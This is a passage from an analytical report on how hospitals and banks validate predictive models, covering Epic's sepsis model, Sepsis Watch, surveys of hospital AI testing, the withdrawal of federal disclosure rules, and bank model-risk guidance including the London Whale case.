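In July 2021 STAT reported that Epic was paying hospitals to adopt its predictive models. Under an "honor roll" programme that Epic launched in 2017, hospitals that started using the company's algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the programme was voluntary. It did require a sepsis prediction model, since sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals, but a hospital could qualify with another vendor's model or its own.

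This reply weakens the suggestion that Epic was paying specifically for the use of its own model. For a hospital that already ran Epic's software, though, the free model was probably the easiest way to qualify. The payments also covered other upgrades, and STAT's findings do not establish that any hospital adopted the model for the money. More importantly for oversight, a payment for having a model in use gives a hospital no reason to test it and a reason to keep using it if a test goes badly. Glenn Cohen, a health law scholar at Harvard, pointed out that Epic had not published its criteria for the payments, so outsiders could not check whether the payments rewarded testing.

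### Version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan team published, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. It also replaced the original formula with a model that combines many small decision trees, and let hospitals train this model on their own past patients, which Epic calls localisation.

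*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study. All four systems had localised the model. They had also kept version 1 running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

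Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. This time, independent testers largely confirmed the range Epic had reported from its own tests, 0.83 to 0.86. Oregon's result was within that range, Emory's and MetroHealth's were above it, and Michigan's was just below.

The new model also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check at Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the north-eastern United States. Leaving out scores from after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under Sepsis-3, but leaving out those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.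 That is still far better than the 0.47 that Dutta and colleagues cite for version 1 in the 2024 Michigan study when the researchers counted only predictions from before treatment.

The version of Sepsis-3 that researchers can compute from records still depends partly on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a culture and received antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would not appear among the model's misses. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model against three common definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

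### Why a hospital can't copy another's threshold

To compare the four health systems, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
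| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first row leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and no choice of threshold would help them.

The PPV formula gives, for Michigan and Oregon:

Michigan: (0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

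Oregon: (0.064 × 0.60) / (0.064 × 0.60 + 0.936 × 0.12) = 0.0384 / 0.1507 ≈ 0.25

For every 1,000 encounters, the model would flag about 188 in Michigan, of which 25 would involve sepsis. In Oregon it would flag about 151, of which 38 would involve sepsis. The Oregon share works out to 0.25 rather than the 0.26 in the table because of rounding.

The higher rate of sepsis in Oregon explains only part of the gap. Oregon's patients started with 1.6 times the odds of sepsis that Michigan's had. A flag then multiplied the odds by 5.0 in Oregon (0.60 / 0.12) and by 3.5 in Michigan (0.60 / 0.17). Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan, yet a flag was more likely to be correct at MetroHealth because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% in Michigan.

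If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, the model could not have caught more cases and would almost certainly have caught fewer, because every patient who scores above 37 also scores above 14. Staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alerts, which they might well have welcomed. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold, the model would have caught more cases but also raised more false alarms. The same score also doesn't mean the same thing at both sites, because each had trained the model on its own patients and the scores are not probabilities.

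A vendor's suggested threshold has the same weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for an initial evaluation of version 2 and left each health system to choose its own after local testing. At 25, Michigan would have caught less than 60% of its cases, and the other three systems would have caught more than 60%. Wong and colleagues used 60% as a common figure for their comparison, so it is not a target that every hospital should adopt.

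A threshold can go out of date within one hospital, too. Patel and colleagues point out that two studies of version 1 at Michigan used a threshold of 6 and found similar AUROCs, but one reported a PPV of 12% and the other 8%. The studies used somewhat different periods and definitions of sepsis.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The PPVs in the table count each hospital stay once, but the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts about the same one. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours.

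Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the model's accuracy at Tufts Medicine, a Boston-area network of three hospitals, which ran version 2 without localising it or showing staff the scores. Counting each of 31,951 hospitalisations once, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

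One reason is that patients without sepsis usually leave hospital sooner, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them. This raises the model's score when results are counted by hospital stay. But 0.62 is also lower than other teams found with their own versions of this method. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an 8-hour limit. Both teams used localised models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay before averaging. This probably made the task harder, because the model's score could not benefit from most sepsis beginning soon after arrival.

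To reduce repeated alerts, Wong and colleagues recommend muting them for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, however, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms were silencing later, well-timed alerts. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the muting rule along with the model.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues, who work mainly at Northwell Health in New York, combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For version 1 of the sepsis model, the combined AUROC was 0.65. Epic's figures were also too high for its models of unplanned readmission (0.73 against a combined 0.70) and of death within a year (0.89 against 0.76). Its figure was about right for the "deterioration index", which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care (0.80 against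 0.79). Results varied so much between sites that the combined figures are a poor guide to how well a model will work at a particular hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, to budget for testing and monitoring, and to consider localising the model.

Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that the four-system study had since validated its current sepsis model. It added that the call for local validation matched its guidance to customers. This is a fair answer for version 2, but by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to localise version 2, which a small hospital may not have. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000.

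### Sepsis Watch

Some models work well at a new hospital. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed its own model, a neural network called Sepsis Watch, and has used it since November 2018. During development, clinicians, administrators and data scientists worked out together how staff would respond to the model's output, as *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes.

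*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four. Duke had trained the model on patients from 2014 and 2015, and the Ohio data came from 2020 and 2021, so the model still performed well in a different health system, several years later and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

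This is good evidence that performance doesn't have to fall at a new site, but the test was easier than some that Epic's models faced. It covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Version 2 of Epic's model also does best in that setting. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. Most of the researchers came from Duke, three worked for the company Cohere Med, and one was from Summa. They used past records, so they could not tell whether the alerts would have helped patients.

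Sepsis Watch also produced many false alarms. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper, gives PPVs of 16% to 24% at 60% sensitivity, similar to those of Epic's version 2. With a very low threshold, staff at the largest department would have had to screen about 47 alerts for each case of sepsis. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial in which front-line clinicians help choose the threshold. Even a hospital that can use the model without retraining it needs staff who can run such a trial.

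### The skills behind the tests

The testers needed the model's scores, the time of each score, and records of what had happened to the patients, but they did not have to know how to build a sepsis model. In the 2024 Michigan study, the scores were already in the hospital's system, so the researchers only had to extract and analyse them.

The main difficulty was deciding what to compare the scores with. A statistician could have calculated the AUROC of 0.87 correctly and concluded that the model worked. They would have missed the problem unless they knew that doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team included computer scientists and an intensive care doctor, and the Mass General Brigham team had specialists in emergency medicine, infectious disease and hospital data.

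Localising the model took further work. Epic specified the model's design and inputs, but staff at Mass General Brigham had to match each input to the corresponding item in their records before they could train it. They also wrote the database queries that identified sepsis cases, and checked the queries by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records. An error at this stage could resemble the one in Allegheny, where faulty queries returned zeros.

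The staff at Mass General Brigham did all this before any clinician saw a score. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study could not run both versions silently because they already depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers therefore had to consider whether the new alerts had changed what doctors ordered, which could in turn change which patients counted as having sepsis. They found no sign of this in the overall sepsis rates, but a hospital that tests a model before launch does not have this problem. All of these testers worked in large health systems, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them in-house.

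## Which American hospitals can test their AI, and what the others rely on

About four in five American hospitals that use predictive AI say they have tested at least some of it on their own patients. Fewer have tested most of it, and independent hospitals are much less likely to have tested theirs than hospitals that belong to a larger group.

These figures come from an annual survey that the American Hospital Association runs with federal funding. The association sends it to the chief executive of every hospital and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology fill it in. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of answers in a federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that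 responded less often, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that responded because they had a good AI programme to report.

### How much testing has increased

For 2023, MedTech Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients. For 2024, the federal brief gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the increase comes from a change in what the researchers counted.

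Hospitals report in the survey what share of their models they have evaluated, choosing from all, most, some, few, none and "don't know". The 82% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, and the 2023 figure on the same count was already 80%. The lower 2023 figures count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so comparing them with the 82% makes the increase look much larger than it was. Chang and colleagues find that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share testing all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

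The result also depends on which hospitals are in the sample. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models run outside their records software. It found that 66% of hospitals checked models for accuracy and 53% for bias. Only 47% checked all or most of their models for both and also monitored them after launch. A third did none of these for most of their models, although some of them had tested a few.

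In the federal brief, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% that said they had tested none. The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital probably isn't using any test results.

### Which hospitals test

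The brief breaks the stricter figures down by type of hospital. Critical access hospitals are very small hospitals far from any other.

| Hospitals that tested all or most of their models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
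| Market-leading records vendor (Epic) | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other records vendors | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The increase in accuracy testing came from hospitals in health systems and from Epic's customers. The share of independent hospitals that test for accuracy did not rise, and the gap between them and system members grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. The difference between Epic's customers and those of other vendors may reflect which hospitals buy Epic's software more than anything Epic does for them.

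Most of the hospitals that use predictive AI but have not reported testing most of their models belong to a hospital system. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members. Among these users, 59% of the independent hospitals and 24% of the system members had not reported testing most of their models. That is about 22% of all independent hospitals (0.37 × 0.59) and 21% of all system members (0.86 × 0.24). The shares are similar, but about seven in ten hospitals belong to a system.

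Hospitals that belong to a health system may not have the expertise to test AI either. Non-academic systems usually lack the resources of academic centers to evaluate how AI will perform for them, according to *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, a pilot study at a non-academic health system. The study also reports that 84% of the country's 639 health systems operate in a single state, typically with two hospitals and about 400 beds.

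The newest survey shows a similar divide in who builds models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some AI in 2025. Predictive AI was used by 69%, and generative AI by 77%, mostly to write up notes from recorded consultations. The question about predictive AI was different in the 2025 survey, so the 69% doesn't mean that use fell from the 71% in the 2024 brief. Among hospitals with predictive AI, those in health systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use models they had developed themselves, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics. Hospitals with high operating margins were 15 points more likely than the rest to use their own models.

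In the 2023 data, local testing was more common at hospitals that developed their own models, and building a model normally requires the skills to test one. But Richwine and colleagues think most "self-developed" AI is commercial AI that a hospital has modified, for example by writing its own prompts. A hospital can do that without employing anyone who could design a validation study.

### What a reported evaluation can leave out

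The survey question is whether a hospital has evaluated its models "using data from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can truthfully answer yes even if its system tested the model only at the main teaching hospital. The Epic sepsis model's performance differed a lot between hospitals, so such a test may be a poor guide to how well the model works at the small one.

The survey question also doesn't cover how the evaluator defined a true case, which scores they counted, or whether anyone changed the threshold afterwards. A hospital that had tested the Epic model on scores from the entire stay, and been misled by the resulting high AUROC, would give the same answer as one that had noticed the problem. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers also warned that hospitals may have overstated how much they evaluate in the 2023 figures because of public concern about biased algorithms.

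Responsibility is also spread widely. Three quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Two thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI. Chang and colleagues compare this favourably to the layers of control in banks, but each group may also be assuming that another has run the test. The survey recorded who was accountable and not who did the work, so it can't show which reading is right.

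### Why small hospitals struggle even with a statistician

*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a literature review, finds that limited data make evaluations of predictive models less robust in rural areas.

Suppose a small hospital has 1,000 patient encounters a year and the second version of Epic's sepsis model performs there as it did at Michigan. The model would flag about 188 patients, of whom 25 would have sepsis, and miss another 16 who had it. The hospital would estimate the PPV, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, at 13% (25 / 188), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 18%. That is precise enough for the hospital to tell staff that most alerts will be false.

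The estimated sensitivity would be 25/41, or 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 76%. The hospital wouldn't know whether the model misses a quarter of its sepsis cases or more than half. It would need about 370 sepsis cases to narrow the interval to five points either side. Collecting them would take nine years, and by then the patients, the staff and probably the model would have changed.

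A small hospital can learn fairly quickly how many false alarms a model raises, but not how many patients it misses. Hiring an evaluator wouldn't solve this. The hospital has to pool its data with similar hospitals or rely on results from elsewhere.

### How a well-staffed health system does it

Duke University's health system, which developed Sepsis Watch, set up a committee in 2021 to oversee the algorithms that inform its patients' care. By 2022 it was managing 52 models. The committee reviews the evidence on each model before letting it move from one stage to the next.

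At intake, the people who want to use the model register it and explain what it is for. The hospital should also decide then how staff will respond to alerts, because even an accurate model doesn't help if nobody can act on it. The model then runs silently on current patients while evaluators compare its scores with what happens to them. Testing on past records is not enough, because a live system may receive data later, or in a different form, than the records suggest. If the silent test goes well, a limited launch can show whether the alerts improve care. General use follows, with a plan for monitoring.

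Monitoring gets harder once staff act on the alerts. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops organ failure, the records may count a useful alert as a false alarm. Hospitals can still learn from how reviewers responded to the output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on AI in American health care, recommends recording every overridden alert and reversed decision. Its example comes from outside hospitals, in Medicare's trial of AI for deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. The AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Without a record of those decisions, nobody could ask whether the AI had been wrong, though the figure isn't necessarily an error rate, because an AI may withhold approval simply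 to pass a difficult request to a person.

The last stage is retiring the model. Hospitals can easily neglect this because an old model keeps producing scores. Many were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after the second came out.

Hospitals need clinicians, statisticians and people who know their data to do all of this for every model, and again after major updates. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, concludes that most hospitals don't have the infrastructure or trained staff for this kind of continuous supervision.

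### Shared laboratories, networks and guidance

In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, joined federal officials in proposing a national network of specialised laboratories to test health AI. A laboratory could test a model on data from several health systems and publish the results, so thousands of hospitals would not have to repeat the work. It could also catch a vendor that had counted scores its model produced after treatment began.

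A laboratory would be most useful for rejecting bad models. If a sepsis model failed on the records of ten varied hospitals, a small hospital would have good reason not to buy it. If the model passed, the hospital would still need to set its own threshold. It would also need to check that the software was reading its data correctly, which an outside laboratory cannot do. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries corrupted the scores, and testing the same model on clean data elsewhere would not have revealed the problem.

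Networks can help hospitals by lending them experts. The Health AI Partnership, whose work Richwine and colleagues cite, has a practice network that supports organisations with fewer resources. An outside expert can help a hospital design a silent trial, find the right data fields and interpret the result. A network could also pool data from similar small hospitals to get enough cases, though the average might hide one hospital where the model works badly. Hospitals still need someone on their own staff who would notice if the number of alerts doubled and would know whom to call, because a network can't easily lend someone who is there every week.

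The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with CHAI in September 2025 on topics including governance, local validation, monitoring and staff training. The guidance is useful for a hospital that doesn't know where to start, and it may help a chief medical officer argue for a budget. But it doesn't give a hospital the ability to run a validation study.

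### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, hospitals have also been able to rely on a federal rule that requires makers of certified records software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, the data behind it, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals when the federal health department issued the rule (HHS, 2023). ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the rule covers tools a vendor supplies as part of its certified product. A hospital that buys a model separately from another company therefore does not have the same guarantee.

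ONC, the office within HHS that certifies records software, has withdrawn the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to strip the AI disclosures from another. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still drops the AI disclosures completely, along with vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December.

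ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, so the cost of the AI disclosures can't be worked out from that figure. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, welcomed several of HTI-5's changes but did not mention the disclosures.

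According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the transparency requirements. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were mainly useful to the staff who buy AI and oversee its safety. A group representing medical practices warned that practices could have to do more of the evaluation themselves and face more liability (Healthcare Innovation, *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*). AMIA (2026), the professional association for medical informatics, supported the rule's general aims but cautioned that removing the requirements could introduce unintended risks.

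I think the critics are more convincing about who the readers were. A description of the training data is useful to an evaluator, though not to a nurse on a night shift. For example, if a vendor discloses that it counted sepsis cases from billing codes, the evaluator knows what to check first. FDA review of medical devices is also only a partial replacement, because it doesn't cover many of the decision-support tools in records software.

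Still, the disclosures could not replace a local test, because they consisted of the vendor's own figures. A hospital that read all 31 facts but ran no test of its own would not have known how many of its patients the model missed.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to do so at purchase and with every update. A large health system probably has the bargaining power to get it and staff who can interpret it. Small independent hospitals, which test the least, will often have neither. In June 2026, four months before ONC issued the final rule, HHS officials said that the health sector had asked the department for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

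## Banks: model validators with the standing to object

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It set out how banks should look for faults in their models, both those they built and those they bought. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It shaped how American banks staffed their model teams for fifteen years, until the regulators replaced it in April 2026 with a shorter and looser text.

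Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much they could lose. Their regulators were mainly concerned with harm to the bank. If a credit model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the bank loses a little profit and the borrower may lose a home, but only the bank's loss counts as "model risk" in the regulators' sense. Even so, bank regulators have described what an organisation needs to know about a model it relies on more fully than any hospital regulator has.

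### Incentives, competence and influence

The central idea in SR 11-7 is *effective challenge*, which the regulators defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on three things:

- Incentives. The people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who developed it or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Banks can also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.
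- Competence. Validators need technical skill and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model. They should question the developer, but not rely on the developer alone.
- Influence. Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a boss senior enough to make sure that somebody fixes the problems they find.

These correspond fairly closely to three of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power. The regulators also suggested that a bank can show its validators have influence by pointing to actual cases in which their work led it to change a model or how it used one. By this test, a validation team that has approved every model for ten years would need to explain why.

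The regulators wanted validators to be separate from developers so that validation would be objective. They still allowed developers and users to do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically, but they did not want banks to depend on the users. A trader or loan manager may ask good questions about a model output they dislike, but people are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

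### One credit model, start to finish

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts, and the bank's validators would have work in each.

The validators start with *conceptual soundness*, or whether the model's design makes sense for this bank. The vendor should explain how the model works and which borrowers were in its training data. If those were mostly salaried employees and the bank lends mainly to seasonal workers, the validators have found a likely weakness before running any test. They can vary the inputs and watch the output even if the vendor refuses to show them the code. The model is probably unstable if a 1% change in income doubles the predicted risk.

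*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose the bank makes 5,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 2%, so it expects 100 defaults. If the predictions are right and borrowers default independently, 95% of such groups would have between about 81 and 119 defaults. If 150 borrowers default, the validators have to find out why. The model may lack an important factor, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. If the model still ranks borrowers well, the bank could correct the probabilities and keep it.

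A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, whereas a hospital testing a sepsis model can usually find out what happened to the patients the model failed to flag. The bank can therefore tell from its loan outcomes that its model is too generous more easily than that it is too strict.

Small banks, like small hospitals, have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A bank with 300 such loans would expect six defaults, and it could not tell a true default rate of 2% from one of 3%. Comparing the model with another one helps, and the regulators suggested using models from other vendors or industry consortia, and data from credit bureaus. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than loan outcomes, because both models may make the same mistake.

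*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the model goes into use. Validators check that the data still arrive complete and correct, and they watch for changes in the business. For example, if the bank stops asking for proof of income, a model built on verified incomes may become inaccurate well before the first defaults appear. Validators therefore need early signs, such as missed payments in the first few months.

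Validators also study overrides. If loan officers often reject a model's advice, or their overrides regularly turn out better than the model, the model probably needs revision. In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve asks banks to review every model at least once a year. If validators find a serious deficiency, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until someone fixes it.

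### The London Whale

When SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase had a model review group separate from the developers. Less than a year later, the group approved a badly flawed model.

A London team in the bank's Chief Investment Office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed one member of the team the London Whale because his positions were so large. In 2012 the team's portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

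In January of that year, the portfolio had pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much the bank could lose on all but its worst days. At the end of the month, the Model Review Group approved a new VaR model that the investment office had developed. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the new model immediately cut the VaR by about half, which ended the breach and let the traders take more risk. In May the bank withdrew the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

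JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before and had not received the support he asked for. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as the developer had intended. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average (10 / 105) but only 4.8% of the sum (10 / 210). The mistake halved the measured movements and made the portfolio look safer than it was.

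The reviewers noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but they approved the model with a plan for the investment office to automate the process. Neither they nor the office's risk managers checked whether this had happened. The reviewers asked for only limited back-testing, which compares past forecasts with actual results. They also didn't compare the new model's figures with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and therefore more accurate. The investment office had pressed for a quick decision, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their review as a result.

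SR 11-7 had already covered most of this. The regulators warned that spreadsheets are particularly prone to error, and recommended testing an old and a revised model side by side against actual outcomes. They also noted that users seldom question a result in their favour, and JPMorgan's traders had good reason to welcome a lower VaR. The bank's reviewers were formally independent, but they either did not see how much the missing tests mattered or did not feel able to delay the approval.

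The bank also owned the model's code and data and employed its developer, advantages that the buyer of a vendor's model lacks. This in-house knowledge did not help, because the people with the power to reject the model didn't use that knowledge to find the error.

Even a correct VaR might not have prevented the losses, because managers ignored other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's risk measures projected in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

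### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a single text issued under three numbers. The Federal Reserve's version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". It also keeps the three parts of validation but covers them in much less detail.

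The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, but the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter covered every bank the Fed supervised, in proportion to size.

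SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. Without enforceable standards, validators have a weaker position inside the bank. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn that examiners would object to its use. Now the validator has to argue that the model is dangerous, which is harder to show before anything has gone wrong.

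The regulators also put less weight on separate reporting lines. They now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2011 text also judged independence by its results, though Orrick calls it a notable shift. JPMorgan's experience partly supports the regulators, because a separate review group was not enough there, but it doesn't show that reviewers would have done better reporting to the traders.

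The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, advances in modelling and industry feedback as reasons for the change. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the old guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. According to Orrick, both the industry and the OCC thought it had become more of a rulebook than intended, especially at small community banks. The complaint is reasonable, because a bank with three simple models gains little from paperwork designed for one with hundreds, and the paperwork takes staff time away from testing.

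### Two sets of instructions for a bought model

Both texts have a section on products from vendors and other outside suppliers.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Same principles as for in-house models, with some changes to the process | The principles still apply |
| Choosing a product | Banks should have a process for selecting vendor models | Nothing specific |
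| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require evidence on design and intended use; vendors should supply test results and state the model's limits | Banks should understand the model's soundness, design, data and performance |
| Who validates | Banks validate their own use of the product | "either by internal or outside parties" |
| If the vendor withholds the code | Rely more on varying the inputs and on comparison with other models | Acknowledges the problem but names no substitute |
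| Development data | Check how well they represent the bank's situation | Understand them |
| Monitoring by the vendor | Banks should expect it, with results disclosed to clients | Nothing |
| Monitoring by the bank | Ongoing, using the bank's own outcomes | Ongoing, to check that the model is accurate, reliable and fit for purpose |
| Customisation | Document and justify it | Document, justify and evaluate it |
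| Knowledge inside the bank | "as much knowledge in-house as possible" | Nothing |
| If the vendor disappears | Have a contingency plan | Nothing |

In 2011, regulators wanted banks to keep knowledge in-house in case the vendor closed or either side ended the contract, leaving the bank to carry on without the vendor's experts. SR 26-2 still allows banks to prepare for this, but a validator can no longer cite the 2011 wording when asking for staff.

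SR 26-2 lets banks hire outsiders to validate models, as SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 required that a designated person inside the bank be able to understand and evaluate the results. SR 26-2 asks for "proper oversight" of outside work but does not say what the overseer must be able to understand. If nobody at a bank can follow the consultant's report, the bank is trusting the consultant much as it trusted the vendor, who has an interest in selling the product.

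An outside validator may still be the better choice for many small banks. A specialist who tests the same vendor's credit model for twenty banks will probably know its faults better than one employee who reviews it once a year. In 2011 the regulators accepted that a small bank could meet their standards without a staff of model developers. But the bank had to choose models and variables that suited its business, so it needed someone on staff who knew that business well enough to make the choice.

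### Generative AI and the promised request for information

SR 26-2 applies to traditional statistical models and to AI, except generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions such as moving money. The agencies left out these two kinds because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads their bank statements and recommends a decision. Banks have to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems from their own risk management practices.

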